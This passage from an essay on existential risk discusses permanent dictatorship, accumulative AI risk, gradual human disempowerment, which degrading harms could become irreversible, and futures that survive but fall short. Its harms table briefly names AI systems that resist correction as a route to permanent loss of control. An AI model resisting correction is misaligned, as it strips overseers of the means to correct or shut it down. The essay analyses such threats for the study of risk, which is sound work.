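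As time passed, the regime's subjects would gain some evidence about whether it was permanent. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that it is permanent and a 90 per cent chance that it is an ordinary regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year.

| Years since the takeover | Chance that the regime is still in power | Chance that it is permanent, if it is still in power |
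|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 69 | 55% | 18% |
| 219 | 20% | 50% |
| 500 | 11% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99.96% |

On these assumptions, hope would stop being reasonable after a few centuries. The dictators could delay that by staging near-successes for the resistance or by falsifying history so that nobody knew how long they had ruled. The first generation would have the best chance of stopping the regime before it was secure, but the least evidence that the matter was urgent.

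The bottom row also matters to people living today. The regime has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that it is permanent rather than from the 1 per cent yearly rate. When estimating the risk of stable totalitarianism, it is therefore more useful to ask how likely it is that technology could remove the causes of past dictatorships' fall than to average their lifespans.

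Definitions that use expected value also have difficulty with a long-established dictatorship. Greaves imagines that a permanent takeover happened in 2010 and that everyone has known about it since. By 2023, people would already expect a bleak future, so thinking about the takeover would not lower their expectations, and these definitions would seem to imply that it was not a catastrophe. One answer is to judge an event by the probabilities that held before it happened.

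### Slow routes to a permanent loss

A loss of freedom can begin gradually, without a takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. In the decisive version, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, for example by turning the world's resources into paperclips after being told to make as many as possible. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

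The accumulative mechanism has four stages. First, AI systems cause local damage in several places. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military. The damage then reinforces itself, for example when surveillance provokes resistance and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, society crosses a threshold beyond which it can no longer correct itself.

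Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own over 70 per cent of all wealth. Faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are open to attack. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who have learned to distrust all information reject official instructions, and governments busy with their own crises can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

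Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to guard against decisive risks, and a network of regulators to guard against accumulative ones. These regulators would watch separate sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

In response to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh points out that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere but not why people would never rebuild, and a collapse has to be unrecoverable to be existential. The scenario is more convincing as an account of how AI could cause a global catastrophe than an existential one.

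Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, avoid this difficulty by arguing only that existing AI systems can act as existential risk factors. For instance, a race between the United States and China to lead in AI could make war more likely and cause both countries to neglect safety. Like human downgrading, these effects could increase existential risk without being permanent.

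In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence slowly, without a sudden collapse. Their argument resembles the "intelligence curse" that Tristan Harris warns about, but it covers culture as well as money and political power, since ideas have so far needed people to spread them. As AI takes over in each area, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. Each change also weakens people's defences against the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws that might otherwise have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI system rebels, and they regard such a loss as an existential catastrophe.

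This mechanism explains irreversibility better than Kasirzadeh's scenario does. A society that has collapsed may recover because people still have the skills and motives to rebuild it, but people who have lost their influence to a system that works well without them have no obvious way to get it back.

One reply is that people don't need to work to keep power. Shareholders control companies they never work for, and pensioners vote. If people owned the AI systems and those systems did what their owners wanted, people could continue to direct the economy. But property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to drift away from human interests. The disagreement is largely about whether laws that people pass while they still have bargaining power would hold after they lose it. The example of pensioners is only partly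 reassuring, because workers who expect to retire one day have a reason to protect pensioners' rights.

Another reply is that trustworthy AI advisers could warn people about the drift in time to stop it. Warnings would help people who didn't see the danger, but not a company or country that saw it clearly and still expected to lose to its competitors if it alone kept people in charge.

### Which degrading harms could become irreversible

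The Center for Humane Technology lists many harms but does not say which could become permanent. A harm becomes hard to reverse when it damages whatever people would use to reverse it, and the center's examples vary a good deal in how much they do this.

| Harm | What could make it irreversible | What could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction and loneliness | People stop wanting anything else | Better design, or a generation with different habits |
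| Distrust and the loss of shared facts | People can't agree on who should regulate the companies responsible | Reliable ways to prove where a recording came from |
| Loss of work and bargaining power | Strikes no longer threaten anyone | Ownership and voting rights that people secure in advance |
| Surveillance and concentrated power | Rulers find opponents before they can organise | Splits among the rulers, or rivals abroad |
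| Loss of control over AI systems | The systems resist correction, or nobody can manage without them | Shutting them down, if people have kept the means to do without them |

A surveillance state and an AI system that resists correction have the strongest mechanisms for making a loss permanent, because each acts directly against the people who would remove it. The case that lost bargaining power would be permanent is nearly as strong, but it depends on how completely AI replaces human work.

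Today's concentrations of power look reversible. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute in 2021, when Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The dispute showed that technology companies could put real pressure on a government, but it ended in an agreement rather than the government's surrender.

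Distrust is harder to classify as permanent or temporary. It slows every attempt at a remedy, including attempts to restore trust, but societies have recovered from deep divisions before. It seems more likely to cause a permanent loss by leaving people unable to stop a would-be dictator than by lasting forever.

Distraction and loneliness, the harms that the center first called existential, are the least likely to become permanent. They seem able to become permanent only through something like a desired dystopia. People might come to prefer the company of chatbots so strongly that they no longer missed one another, and would not want to go back even though they were free to. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether human friendship matters only for the pleasure it gives.

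### Surviving but missing most of what was possible

In their 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that humanity could avoid every catastrophe, build a free and prosperous civilisation, and still achieve only a small part of its potential value. A society might look wonderful to its members while making one large moral mistake, for example about whether digital minds can suffer or how to use the resources of space. People in the past made mistakes on that scale without noticing, as many slave-owners did.

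Like *Beyond Existential Risk*, the series separates the chance of surviving from the value of the future if humanity survives. If the best possible future is worth 100, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future after survival is worth 10 on average, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Making survival certain would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Making the surviving future as good as possible instead would raise it to 80, a gain of 72, or 36 times as much. This compares the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve, and people have a better idea of how to prevent a pandemic than of how to make the next million years go better.

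Calling every disappointing future an existential catastrophe would stretch the category too far. With the same numbers, a future worth 10 is an improvement on the 8 that people could expect beforehand. Greaves also points out that a catastrophe has to be something that happens, whereas never settling space is naturally described as the absence of an event. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the problem by treating survival and the quality of the surviving future as separate goals.

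According to the EA Forum page, a world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia for a classical utilitarian if it ruled out something far better. Most people would be surprised by this use of the word.

Under Greaves's formula, whether locking in such a world would be an existential catastrophe depends on what else was likely. If this comfortable world is worth 1, and humanity otherwise has a 10 per cent chance of a magnificent future worth 91, the expected value is 0.1 × 91 + 0.9 × 1 = 10. Locking in the comfortable world then destroys nine-tenths of the expected value, which is enough to count when α is 0.5. If the chance of the magnificent future is only one in a thousand, the expected value is about 1.09, and locking in the comfortable world destroys about 8 per cent of it. Two people could therefore agree that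 life in the comfortable world would be pleasant, and about what would be better, but disagree about whether locking it in was a catastrophe because one of them had thought the better future more likely.
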